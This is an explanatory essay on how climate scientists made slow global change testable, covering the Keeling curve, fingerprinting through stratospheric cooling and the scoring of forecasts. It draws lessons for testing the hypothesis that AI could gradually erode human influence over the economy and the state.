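# How climate science made a slow global change testable, and what research on structural AI risk could take from it

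## Why slow and diffuse changes are hard to test

Detection and attribution is the branch of climate science that tests whether the climate has changed by more than its usual variation, and estimates how much each possible cause contributed. Researchers developed it because they could not answer these questions by experiment. There is only one Earth, its temperature varies from year to year even without any external cause, and human influence builds up over decades from millions of sources.

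For the first half of the twentieth century, nobody knew how to confirm or refute the idea that people were warming the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures, and in 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued from weather-station records that the warming had begun. Meteorologists doubted that the station readings were reliable and that carbon dioxide was accumulating, and they pointed out that temperatures had drifted before. Callendar had no good answer, because the continuous record of carbon dioxide now known as the Keeling curve began only in 1958, and scientists had no agreed estimate of how far temperature drifts by itself.

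Agreement took decades more. In *Detection and Attribution of Climate Change*, Bindoff, Stott and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They write that at the first IPCC assessment, in 1990, there was little observational evidence of a detectable human influence. The second assessment, in 1995, found evidence of "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2013 they put the probability that human activities had caused more than half of the warming since 1951 at 95 percent or higher.

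Claims about structural AI risk are at an earlier stage. Structural risks are harms that arise from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) traces these risks to interactions within the system around AI, including the rules that shape people's and firms' incentives. Pilditch adds that this system also shapes later AI development.

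A prominent example is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve people now, as far as they do, because people steer them, both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because economies and states cannot run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it. Wages then stop being the main way money reaches people, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, since economic power brings political and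 cultural influence. None of this requires a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction.

Several critics find this scenario too loosely specified to judge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedbacks that make matters worse and leaves out the opposition and conflict that would probably change its course. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds the discussion too abstract to assess and particularly doubts the economic step. It argues that people who own capital would still collect income even without wages, so power would more likely concentrate in a few human hands than be lost by everyone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines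 the term, and warns that small decreases in control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

The harsher charge, that such claims are unfalsifiable, comes from a related dispute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. It calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its testable predictions are only about future superintelligent systems and not about earlier ones. Gradual disempowerment should be easier to test, because a gradual process should leave traces along the way. But someone has to specify which traces to expect, how large they should be, and how they would differ from the traces of other changes happening at the same time.

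### What makes a change diffuse

Greenhouse warming shows why slow and diffuse changes are hard to test. It has no single source. *Detection and attribution*, a set of lecture slides by Zwiers and Wen, reproduces the IPCC's estimates of how much each emission changed the planet's energy balance between 1750 and 2011. Carbon dioxide emissions added 1.68 watts per square metre and methane 0.97, while nitrous oxide and the halocarbons (a family of industrial gases) added less than 0.2 each. Haze particles had a cooling effect, partly through their influence on clouds. The total human contribution also grew slowly, from 0.57 watts per square metre in 1950 to 1.25 in 1980 and 2.29 in 2011. For comparison, the planet absorbs roughly 240 watts per square metre from the sun.

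Background variation can hide a slow change for years. The world warmed by about 0.6°C between 1951 and 2010, but the trend was weaker between 1998 and 2012, and someone who looked only at those fifteen years could easily have concluded that the warming was over. Bindoff and colleagues attributed about half of the slowdown to the climate's own fluctuations and the rest mainly to volcanic eruptions and a dip in the solar cycle, with only medium confidence in the split.

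Slow changes are also hard to test because they have rival explanations. The sun, volcanoes and natural drift all affect temperature, and a slow rise will correlate with almost anything else that rises slowly. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024), in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, warn that a standard regression could find a statistically significant link between global temperature and any steadily increasing series, such as ice cream sales or the number of pet dogs. A medical researcher would address this problem by running a trial with a control group. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments with the climate system, which nobody can perform.

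A claim that AI is eroding human influence is hard to test because people adopt AI through countless separate decisions, and there is no second world without AI to compare with. Recessions and elections also move the statistics that would show the erosion, as do other long-running causes such as globalisation.

### Two questions, and the words for them

Climate scientists split the problem into two steps, detection and attribution. In guidance for its assessments, the IPCC (2010) defines detection as demonstrating that the climate, or a system affected by it, has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason for the change. A change is detected if internal variability alone would have only a small chance of producing it, for example less than 10 percent. Attribution means evaluating how much each of several causes contributed to a change, with a stated level of statistical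 confidence. It normally follows detection, but a detected change cannot always be attributed.

An electricity bill can illustrate the difference between detection and attribution. Suppose a household has used an average of 300 kilowatt-hours a month for three years, and its seasonally adjusted use typically differs from that average by 15 (the standard deviation). One month the meter shows 345, which is three standard deviations above average. If the ordinary variation follows a bell curve, use that high occurs in about one month in 740, so the household has detected a change. It does not yet know the cause, because in the same month it bought an old freezer, a lodger moved in, and the weather was unusually cold. Attribution would mean working out, for example, that the freezer used 30 of the extra 45 kilowatt-hours, give or take 5.

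The three ordinary years provide the baseline, which is the level and ordinary variation of a measured quantity before the suspected cause acted. The IPCC (2021) glossary uses "baseline period" for the period against which scientists calculate differences. The freezer's 30 kilowatt-hours are the signal, the part of the change that a given cause produces. Noise is variation that would occur without that cause. Even a perfect meter would show noise, because a household uses more electricity in some months than in others.

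Risser and colleagues call detection and attribution "ultimately a signal-to-noise problem". The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which for the freezer is 30/15, or 2. A small freezer that used 10 kilowatt-hours a month would have a ratio of 0.7, too low to detect from a single bill. Over a year, the noise partly cancels. If the months vary independently, the standard deviation of a twelve-month average is 15/√12, about 4.3, and the small freezer's ratio rises to 2.3. A long record can therefore make a weak signal detectable, provided that the noise averages out. Climate noise averages out more slowly than this household's, because a warm year tends to follow a warm year.

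Attribution also uses the terms "forcing" and "internal variability". A forcing is an outside influence on the climate, such as a volcanic eruption, a change in sunlight, or greenhouse gases from human activity. Internal variability is the fluctuation that the climate produces by itself, such as El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Zwiers and Wen caution that knowing the total forcing is positive isn't enough to identify the cause of the observed warming. The forcing might be too weak to matter, or something else might have caused most of the warming.

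The counterfactual is what would have happened without the suspected cause. The household can find this out by unplugging the freezer for a month, but climate scientists have to calculate it with a model. Bindoff and colleagues say that attribution is impossible without a model, but that it can be anything from a few statistical assumptions to a simulation of the whole global climate, and does not have to be correct in every respect.

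Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence against it than it seems. According to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, a real effect may go undetected because it is small compared with the climate's internal variability or because the chosen measure is insensitive to it. Global average rainfall can be an insensitive measure. Greenhouse gases should make some latitudes wetter and others drier, so the average can stay nearly flat while rainfall changes in many places. Tests can also detect a change that isn't there. At a 10 percent significance threshold, this will happen in about one in ten tests when nothing has changed, so climate scientists look for several lines of evidence that fit together physically.

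### What a study needs

Bindoff and colleagues list four core elements of any detection and attribution study:

1. Observations of one or more indicators. An indicator is a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly in the same way to stand for something they cannot observe directly, and there must be physical grounds for thinking it relevant.
2. A history of the forcings before and during the period, for the suspected cause and also for its rivals.
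3. A quantitative account, normally a model, of how those forcings affect the indicators.
4. An estimate of how much the indicators vary through internal variability alone.

A 2004 study of Canadian forest fires by Nathan Gillett and colleagues, used as an example in the IPCC's 2010 guidance, shows how these fit together. The indicator was the area burnt in each five-year period of the twentieth century. Climate-model runs that included human influences on the atmosphere supplied the forcing and the temperatures expected from it. The researchers measured how the burnt area varied from year to year with fire-season temperature, then applied that relationship to the simulated warming. They estimated internal variability from the year-to-year scatter in the fire record. On this basis they detected a human influence on the area burnt.

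They then had to address other explanations. Better reporting probably did not create the trend, because most of the rise came after satellites had begun to observe the fires. Fires started by people were also an unlikely cause, since lightning accounts for about 85 percent of the area burnt. Firefighting had increased, which should have pushed the numbers down. The second element had the weakest support, because the analysis did not explicitly include the sun and volcanoes. It relied on other work, which had found that natural forcings produced no significant temperature trend over North America in that century.

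With all four elements in place, Bindoff and colleagues' general rule is to attribute part of a change to a cause if the observations agree with a model that includes the cause and disagree with an otherwise identical model that leaves it out. Without the fourth element, nobody can tell whether the change is unusual, and without the third, pet dogs can't be ruled out as a cause.

Climate researchers start with a record that is long and precise enough to show a slow change. They then state what pattern each cause should leave, before they look for it, and measure natural variability, which determines how long a trend must last to stand out. Next they combine many measurements, giving less weight to the noisiest, using a method that the German physicist Klaus Hasselmann devised. Only then do they estimate how much each cause contributed and check whether the remainder looks like natural variability.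 For AI, researchers would first decide what to measure as a loss of human influence, then estimate what would have happened without AI, and finally run a test that could show the gradual disempowerment hypothesis to be wrong.

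## Keeping a long and precise record: the Keeling curve

In 1938, Guy Callendar argued that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was warming the world. He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of it to the air in half a century, and that about three quarters of it was still there. From the way the gas absorbs heat, he calculated that it should be raising temperatures by about 0.003°C a year. Weather stations showed a rise of about 0.005°C a year, which was the same order of magnitude. But his case had a gap, because nobody had tracked the carbon dioxide as it accumulated. He had to compare old readings with recent ones, taken by different chemists in different places, and choose which to trust.

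That choice was hard to defend because chemists had made relatively few measurements of carbon dioxide, and their results varied widely, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve*. Charles David Keeling, a young chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found out why in the mid-1950s. He built a manometer, which measures how much gas a sample contains from its pressure in a known volume. In Pasadena his readings varied widely, probably because of industry. At Big Sur, on a remote part of the Californian coast, the air held more carbon dioxide at night than by day, but every afternoon the level returned to about 310 parts per million (ppm), meaning 310 molecules per million molecules of dry air. He got the same afternoon figure in the rainforests of Washington State and the mountain forests of Arizona.

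Keeling found the explanation in a meteorology textbook. At night a shallow layer of air lies over the ground and collects carbon dioxide from plants and soil. In the afternoon turbulence mixes that layer with the air above, so an afternoon sample represents the air over a large part of the hemisphere. Many earlier chemists had in effect measured the air of their own neighbourhoods, using wet chemical methods that were considerably less accurate than the manometer. A few years of careful measurement might show whether the background of 310 ppm was rising.

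### Which error each choice removed

In 1956 Keeling moved to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, where the oceanographer Roger Revelle wanted large surveys of air and sea every decade or so. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau preferred continuous measurement at fixed stations. Keeling arranged to do both, and the Weather Bureau paid for four infrared gas analysers.

He put one of them on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii with a new weather observatory 3,400 metres above sea level. The remote site avoided most of the contamination from cities and forests, but the volcano's vents release carbon dioxide, people on the island burn fuel, and on some days the wind carries air up from the vegetation below.

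The analyser solved much of the remaining problem. It shines infrared light through a stream of air and measures how much the carbon dioxide absorbs. Because it records continuously, contamination from a passing car shows up as a wobble in an otherwise steady line, which a chemist could not detect from a single flask of air.

An infrared analyser can only compare one gas with another, however, and its response drifts. Keeling therefore had the station staff check it against cylinders of reference gas containing a known amount of carbon dioxide. The cylinders might drift too, so he checked them against other cylinders. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009; the second author is Keeling's son Ralph) describes the whole chain. Staff compared each working cylinder 20 to 30 times in the field with a longer-lasting one, and Scripps compared it another 30 times before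 and after use. The longer-lasting field cylinders went through at least 50 comparisons with a set kept at Scripps. Some of that set went through at least 150 comparisons with gases that Keeling had measured on the manometer. Between 1959 and 1974 the Scripps set drifted by 0.06 ppm.

All this checking still missed a large error. Keeling had mixed his reference gases from carbon dioxide and nitrogen, leaving out oxygen because it might degrade them. In the early 1970s his group discovered that oxygen affects the analysers' response, so every reading since the beginning was 2.5 to 4 ppm too low, an error equal to several years of the rise. The conclusions held because the error was nearly the same every year and most uses of the data depended on differences between years. If Scripps had simply switched to better reference gases in, say, 1965, the record would have shown a false jump of about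 3 ppm. When the group made new reference gases, it kept the old ones so that it could connect the two parts of the series.

Keeling also discarded data. *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) reports that about half of the Mauna Loa charts showed some local disturbance. He kept only periods when the wind blew downslope or strongly from the side and the reading stayed nearly constant for several hours. He could discard data this way without choosing the answer, because the rule depended on the wind and the steadiness of the reading, and a high reading had the same chance of passing as a low one. At La Jolla in California, where air from Los Angeles kept interfering, he used a weaker procedure that relied on the lowest values of each week, but he did not base his main claim on those data.

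He based it on measurements from Antarctica, where he had a continuous analyser at Little America, a base near the coast, and flasks of air from the South Pole. Measuring at a second location guards against mistaking a local change for a global one, which even careful measurement at a single site cannot rule out. If the volcano had slowly begun to leak more gas, the measured carbon dioxide would have risen at Mauna Loa but not at the South Pole.

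Comparing the flask samples with the analyser's readings showed that the grease on the flasks' stopcocks was reacting in the Antarctic sunlight and altering the samples, so Scripps changed how staff stored the flasks. The person taking a sample could also contaminate it by breathing, so Keeling's instructions were to wait for a wind of at least 5 knots, breathe out, breathe in slightly, and walk ten steps into the wind without exhaling. Keeling wrote in 1973 that his technical problems "may never be all properly solved simply because they bore people."

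### A yearly rise smaller than the seasons

The Mauna Loa analyser started in March 1958 and recorded 313 ppm of carbon dioxide on its first day. The level rose in April, peaked in May, and then fell until October, which surprised Keeling. Power cuts had interrupted the measurements for weeks at a time, so the drifting values were hard to interpret at first, but the same pattern came back in 1959.

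This seasonal cycle is the main finding of the 1960 paper. Keeling found it everywhere he had measured in the northern hemisphere, with a larger swing and an earlier minimum towards the north. He found no such cycle south of the equator. He tentatively concluded that land plants caused the cycle. They take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer and release it as they decay, and the southern hemisphere has much less land at the latitudes where growth is seasonal.

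Keeling's paper discusses the long-term rise in carbon dioxide in one paragraph near the end. Wherever he had more than a year of data, the second year's average was higher than the first. At the South Pole, where the record was longest, the level had risen by about 1.3 ppm a year. The abstract reports a "small but persistent increase" only for Antarctica. He was less sure of the increase over the northern Pacific, which he put at between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year.

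The monthly averages from Mauna Loa show why Keeling was more careful about the north. The March average rose from 313.4 ppm in 1958 to 314.0 in 1959 and 314.4 in 1960, or about 0.5 ppm a year. Within 1959, the level fell 4.8 ppm, from 315.3 in May to 310.5 in October. The seasonal swing was therefore almost ten times the annual rise.

If researchers ignore the season, the trend they find in these figures depends heavily on which months they compare. From March 1958 to October 1959, carbon dioxide appears to fall by 2.9 ppm. From October 1959 to March 1960, it appears to rise by 3.9 ppm in five months, a rate of more than 9 ppm a year. Comparing March with March removes the problem because plants are at the same point in their seasonal cycle each time. With a longer record, researchers can correct for the season in all twelve months by calculating the average seasonal cycle and subtracting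 it.

Seasonal adjustment only helps if the instrument can resolve half a part per million. Suppose a chemist's readings each have a random error of 10 ppm (one standard deviation) and the true rise between two years is 0.5 ppm. The chemist would then need about 3,200 readings in each year to get a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. With an error of 0.1 ppm, a single reading in each year gives a ratio of 3.5. The 3,200 readings also help only if their errors are independent. If the chemist moves from a city to the coast between the two years, or changes the chemicals, more readings will only make the chemist more confident in a wrong answer. This is why Callendar could not have solved his problem by collecting more of the old measurements.

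Two years was still a short record. Keeling noticed that the rise at the South Pole, 1.3 ppm a year, was close to the 1.4 ppm he would expect if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air and the oceans absorbed none of it. He warned against that conclusion because a small change in whatever drove the seasonal cycle could be hiding the oceans' effect. Later measurements supported his caution. By 1965 he and his colleagues had found that the gas was accumulating at only about half the rate at which industry produced it. The rise at Mauna Loa averaged 0.86 ppm a year over the 1960s, so the early record had correctly shown an increase but overstated its rate.

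### Where the extra carbon came from

The Keeling curve shows that carbon dioxide is rising, but not why. Warm seawater, volcanoes and forest clearing all release the gas, so scientists needed several other measurements to tie the rise to fossil fuels.

Betts, Jones and colleagues point out in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* that fossil fuels and deforestation have released more than enough carbon dioxide to explain the whole increase in the atmosphere. The increase would have been almost twice as large if plants and oceans had not absorbed some of it. Since people have emitted more carbon dioxide than has stayed in the air, nature as a whole must be removing it and cannot be the net source of the rise.

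The carbon atoms give more direct evidence. About one in a hundred is carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than ordinary carbon-12. Plants take up carbon-12 more readily, so plant material has a smaller share of carbon-13 than the air does. In 1960 Keeling identified plants as the cause of the seasonal cycle, because the carbon that came and went with the seasons had the composition of plant carbon. Coal and oil are the remains of ancient plants, so they are also low in carbon-13. Keeling compared air from 1955–56 with air from 1977–78 and found that the share of carbon-13 had fallen. Carbon from volcanoes or seawater would not have lowered it like this.

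Scientists can use carbon-14 to distinguish carbon dioxide from burning coal and carbon dioxide from burning forests, which is hard to do with carbon-13. Carbon-14 is radioactive and half of it decays in about 5,700 years, so living trees contain some and coal, after millions of years underground, contains none. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess reported that recent wood had less carbon-14 than expected from measurements of older wood, which suggested that carbon from fossil fuels was diluting the carbon-14 in the air. Nuclear weapons tests soon added so much carbon-14 that the dilution became much harder to see.

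Ralph Keeling found another piece of evidence in oxygen. Burning uses up oxygen, but the release of carbon dioxide from the sea or a volcano does not. He was the first to show that the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere is falling (Viste, 2026, *Counting his years in CO2*). The measurement is difficult because oxygen makes up about 21 percent of the air and the changes are a few molecules per million.

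Oxygen measurements can also show how much of the missing carbon went into the oceans and how much into plants, which the carbon dioxide curve alone cannot. Suppose, for simplicity, that burning fuel uses one molecule of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide it produces, and that people emit 100 units of carbon dioxide, of which 50 stay in the air. If the oceans absorbed the other 50, oxygen would fall by 100 units, because dissolving carbon dioxide in water releases no oxygen. If oxygen fell by only 75, plants must have released 25 units as they grew, so they absorbed 25 units of carbon dioxide and the oceans absorbed the other 25.

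The analyser on Mauna Loa measured carbon dioxide, so Keeling's record is not evidence about temperature. It would have looked much the same if carbon dioxide had no effect on climate. Global temperature showed little trend from 1958 until the mid-1970s, while carbon dioxide rose every year. The curve supplies only one of the things that a detection and attribution study needs, the history of one forcing.

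### How the record nearly ended

Sundquist and Keeling recount that the US president's science advisers used the curve in 1965 to predict future carbon dioxide levels, and that by the early 1970s it had helped to launch international research on how the rising gas affects climate. But the programme's funding was insecure. It shut down for a time in 1964, after Congress ordered budget cuts, and according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography it would have ended then if Charles Keeling had not pushed hard to continue it. It was threatened repeatedly during the 1970s and 1980s, as officials at the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tried to transfer responsibility for the work. Charles Keeling told the story in a 1998 memoir, "Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth". According to a history from the American Institute of Physics,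 carbon dioxide monitoring survived mainly because scientists kept seeking money from programmes that were "disorganized, underfunded, and politically fragile".

Part of the difficulty was that research agencies pay for new findings, and reading the same instrument in the same place every day looks like routine work. Sundquist and Keeling think the distinction between research and routine makes little sense for long records. The oxygen error in the reference gases, for example, was discovered because the people running the measurements were also researchers who wanted to know why different analysers disagreed.

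The record has survived its interruptions partly because Keeling had more than one way to measure. When money for the continuous analyser in Antarctica ran out, flask sampling continued, and by then Scripps had fixed the problem with the grease. The Mauna Loa series has a gap in early 1964, but the seasonal cycle is regular enough that researchers can estimate the missing months from the ones around them. In late 2022 the volcano erupted and cut the observatory's power, which left no observations for December. To calculate that year's rise, Betts and colleagues compared January to November 2022 with January to November 2021, so that the seasonal cycle would not distort the result.

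Revelle's surveys every ten years would have cost less, but their results would have been much easier to doubt. Carbon dioxide rose by about 8.6 ppm in the 1960s, and an estimate from two northern surveys made in different seasons could have been wrong by more than half that amount. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography observes that a reader who saw only a handful of points could fairly ask, "Could the rise simply be a random fluctuation?"

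Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is now the main funder of the Scripps measurements, and the technology company Earth Networks provides additional support, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Keeling Curve*. NOAA still runs the observatory, so the record also depends on the US federal budget. In July 2025 The Economist published an opinion piece on what the world would lose if the measurements were cut.

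### Predictions that anyone can check

In *Influence of Mauna Loa*, Keeling called sustained monitoring "an indispensable aid" for validating calculations about the carbon cycle. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, has put this into practice since 2016 by publishing a forecast of each year's rise in carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. It uses a statistical relationship to predict the rise from human emissions, usually the previous year's, and the surface temperature of the equatorial Pacific, which tracks El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña. El Niño makes tropical land hotter and drier, so plants absorb less carbon dioxide and more stays in the air.

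Betts and colleagues, who make the forecasts, publish the results beside them. The ranges are two standard deviations either side.

| Year | Forecast rise (ppm) | Observed rise (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.15 ± 0.53 | 3.39 |
| 2017 | 2.46 ± 0.61 | 2.31 |
| 2018 | 2.29 ± 0.59 | 2.00 |
| 2019 | 2.74 ± 0.58 | 2.90 |
| 2020 | 2.74 ± 0.57 | 2.52 |
| 2021 | 2.29 ± 0.55 | 2.10 |
| 2022 | 2.14 ± 0.52 | 2.11 |
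| 2023 | 1.97 ± 0.52 | 2.57 |
| 2024 | 2.84 ± 0.54 | 3.58 |
| 2025 | 2.26 ± 0.56 | 2.68 |

Eight of the ten results fall inside the forecast range, and the average forecast error was 0.30 ppm. Guessing 2.41 ppm every year, the average rise for the 2010s, would have given an average error of 0.43 ppm, so the method improves on that guess, though less than one might hope. The results for 2023 and 2024 fell outside the range. If the ranges caught 95 percent of outcomes, two or more misses in ten years would happen about 9 percent of the time, so the two misses alone are not strong evidence against the ranges. But both forecasts were too low, and so was the central estimate for 2025.

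The forecasters looked for something their method had left out. *Forecasting the annual CO2 rise at Mauna Loa* (Betts, Jones and colleagues, 2025) names exceptional wildfires in the Americas as a likely contributor in 2024. In Carbon Brief's *Met Office atmospheric CO2 rise now exceeding IPCC 1.5C pathways*, the forecasters say that weaker absorption by land seems to be involved, but that the reasons are not completely clear. Everyone had expected carbon dioxide to rise in 2024, so the size of the rise needed explaining only because the forecasters had published a number and range for it.

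The pandemic tested how small a change the record can detect. When emissions dropped in 2020, the forecasters cut their estimate of that year's CO2 rise from 2.74 to 2.48 ppm, and the observed rise was 2.52 ppm. The revised forecast was closer, but both were within one standard deviation of the forecast error, about 0.28 ppm. The expected effect of the lockdowns was 0.26 ppm, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.9. Even in one of the cleanest records in environmental science, the sharp fall in emissions was too small to identify with confidence from a single year of data.

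The average CO2 level was 427.0 ppm in 2025, and in February 2026 the Met Office forecast 429.4 ± 0.6 ppm for 2026. Its next forecast, published in November, predicts that a strong El Niño will push the level up by 3.51 ppm in 2027, to 432.2 ppm, according to Haberler's *Met Office 2027'de karbon emisyonu konsantrasyonunun 3,51 ppm artabileceğini öngördü* (2026). That is the largest annual rise the office has forecast, just short of the record 3.58 ppm observed in 2024. Subtracting the predicted rise from the 2027 level gives about 428.7 ppm for 2026, at the bottom of February's range or slightly below it. If that holds when the year is complete, February's forecast will have been too high, and the forecasters will have to explain an error in the opposite direction.

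## Stating the expected pattern before looking for it

Once scientists knew that carbon dioxide was rising, they had to predict effects on the climate that other causes would not produce. Surface warming is a poor test, because a brighter sun, a lull in volcanic eruptions (whose haze reflects sunlight) or a recovery from a cold period would also cause it.

Suppose warming over some period has a 95 percent chance if the greenhouse theory is right and an 80 percent chance if the sun is responsible. If the world warms, the odds of the greenhouse theory over the solar theory go up by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Now suppose another measurement has a 95 percent chance of falling if the greenhouse theory is right and a 5 percent chance if the solar theory is right. If it falls, the odds go up by a factor of 19. These percentages are invented, but they show why researchers look for effects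 that rival causes do not share.

More carbon dioxide should cool the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere from roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, while warming the troposphere, the layer beneath it. A brighter sun should warm both, so measuring the stratosphere's temperature can help distinguish the two causes. Climate scientists use the term "fingerprint" for the pattern a cause should leave across places, heights, seasons or variables.

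### Why carbon dioxide warms one layer and cools another

Sunlight mostly passes through the air and heats the ground, which heats the air above it. Warm air rises and mixes, so the surface and the troposphere warm or cool together. The planet loses heat to space as infrared radiation, but greenhouse gases absorb much of what the ground emits, so most of the radiation that escapes comes from higher up. Wetherald explains in *Greenhouse Warming Research* that more carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque to infrared, which raises the average height from which radiation escapes. The air at that height is colder and radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses until the whole troposphere has warmed.

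A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. The planet absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, and an object that radiates that much has a temperature of about −18°C. The troposphere gets colder by about 6.5°C per kilometre, so if the average emission height rises by 150 metres, the emitting air is about 1°C colder. It then radiates nearly 4 watts per square metre less, which is about the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The air below has to warm by about 1°C to make up the difference. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, another greenhouse gas, and the extra vapour roughly doubles the warming.

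Rising air from the surface does not heat the stratosphere in this way. *Perspectives on the importance of complex systems in understanding our climate* (2022) attributes the stratosphere's temperature mainly to ozone, which heats it by absorbing sunlight, and carbon dioxide, which cools it by radiating heat away. Extra carbon dioxide therefore cools the stratosphere. If the sun brightened instead, ozone would absorb more sunlight and the stratosphere would warm.

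Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated both effects in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967). Their model represented the global average atmosphere as a single column of air. It calculated how water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone absorbed and emitted radiation at each height, and mixed the air wherever temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre. It repeated this until the energy entering at the top matched the energy leaving. They kept relative humidity fixed, so warmer air held more water vapour.

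Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) show in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* that earlier researchers had used each of these ingredients but never all together. Several had balanced energy only at the surface, and their answers varied widely. In 1963 Fritz Möller found his results so sensitive to his assumptions that he called the carbon dioxide theory "very questionable", as Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

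Manabe and Wetherald ran their model with 150, 300 and 600 ppm of carbon dioxide. Doubling the concentration from 300 ppm warmed the surface by 2.36°C, and halving it cooled the surface by 2.28°C, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021). Each doubling therefore adds about the same warming. The middle of the stratosphere cooled by several degrees when carbon dioxide doubled, and the cooling grew with height.

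Scientists knew that rising carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere long before they had a full theory of how much. In *Stratospheric cooling explained*, Jeevanjee (2026) writes that the magnitude and structure of the cooling had no robust explanation until that year. *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide* (Cohen, Pincus and Polvani, 2026) supplied one, based mainly on how strongly the gas absorbs different infrared wavelengths.

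### How the causes differ

Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, describe most of the differences in this table.

| Cause | Troposphere | Stratosphere | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Warms | Cools, more strongly with height | Builds up over decades |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms | Follows the sun's output, including its 11-year cycle |
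| Large volcanic eruption | Cools | Warms, less strongly with height | Fades within a few years |
| Sulphate haze from pollution | Cools | Hardly changes | Cooling grew from 1950 to the mid-1970s, then weakened |
| Internal variability | Warms some latitudes, cools others | Warms some latitudes, cools others | Irregular |

Knowing only which layer warms and which cools can still mislead. *State-dependence of CO2 Forcing and its Implications for Climate Sensitivity* (2022) describes how haze from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the surface and warmed the stratosphere. As the haze cleared, the surface warmed again and the stratosphere cooled, as they would if greenhouse gases were increasing. Researchers can tell the two apart because the stratospheric cooling after an eruption lasts only a few years and is weaker higher up, while greenhouse cooling continues for decades and is stronger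 higher up.

Ozone loss is a more serious complication because it also lasted for decades. The stratosphere cools when there is less ozone to absorb sunlight. *Celebrating the anniversary of three key events in climate change science* (Santer, Bonfils and colleagues, 2019) attributes the cooling of the lower stratosphere in forty years of satellite data mainly to human-caused ozone loss. The cooling is therefore good evidence of human influence, though it is weak evidence about carbon dioxide.

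The air between 25 and 50 kilometres up gives a cleaner test, because carbon dioxide has a larger effect there and ozone loss a smaller one. Santer and colleagues found in 2023 that this layer cooled by 1 to 2°C between 1986 and 2022. It cooled faster before 2000, when ozone was still declining and the haze from Pinatubo was clearing, but it kept cooling after ozone began to recover.

Internal variability is an unlikely explanation. Decades of tropospheric warming and stratospheric cooling at all latitudes never occurred in 4,050 years of control runs, which are simulations with no changing forcing. With data from the troposphere alone, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 4.6 and 6.6. Adding the stratosphere raised it to between 37 and 39. These ratios depend on how well the models simulate natural variability, but the models would have to understate it by more than a factor of ten to overturn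 the result. Only one research group has produced maps of observed temperatures in the 25–50 kilometre layer, so nobody can check them against an independent set.

### How much warming to expect

The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report after its chairman, the meteorologist Jule Charney, predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. The estimate came mainly from three-dimensional climate models. Most of the uncertainty concerned clouds, which can strengthen or weaken the warming.

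Jeevanjee and colleagues note that the central estimate is still 3°C. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares the report with what happened over the next forty years. Carbon dioxide rose by about 21 percent and the temperature by about 0.66°C, which is roughly what we would expect if doubling carbon dioxide causes 2.5°C of warming. This is only a rough check, because other greenhouse gases added to the warming, haze reduced it, and the oceans, which warm slowly, had not caught up.

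A correct number can also come from errors that cancel. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 estimate for a cloudless sky was also close to 3°C. According to Jeevanjee and colleagues, it left out the extra warming from changes in clouds and from melting snow and ice, but mistakes in the radiation calculation happened to offset this. The Charney estimate was also easy to satisfy, since any value between 1.5 and 4.5°C would fit. But it would have failed if doubling carbon dioxide had almost no effect, which some critics of the theory expected.

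### Scoring old projections

Projections of temperature over time are easier to score. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

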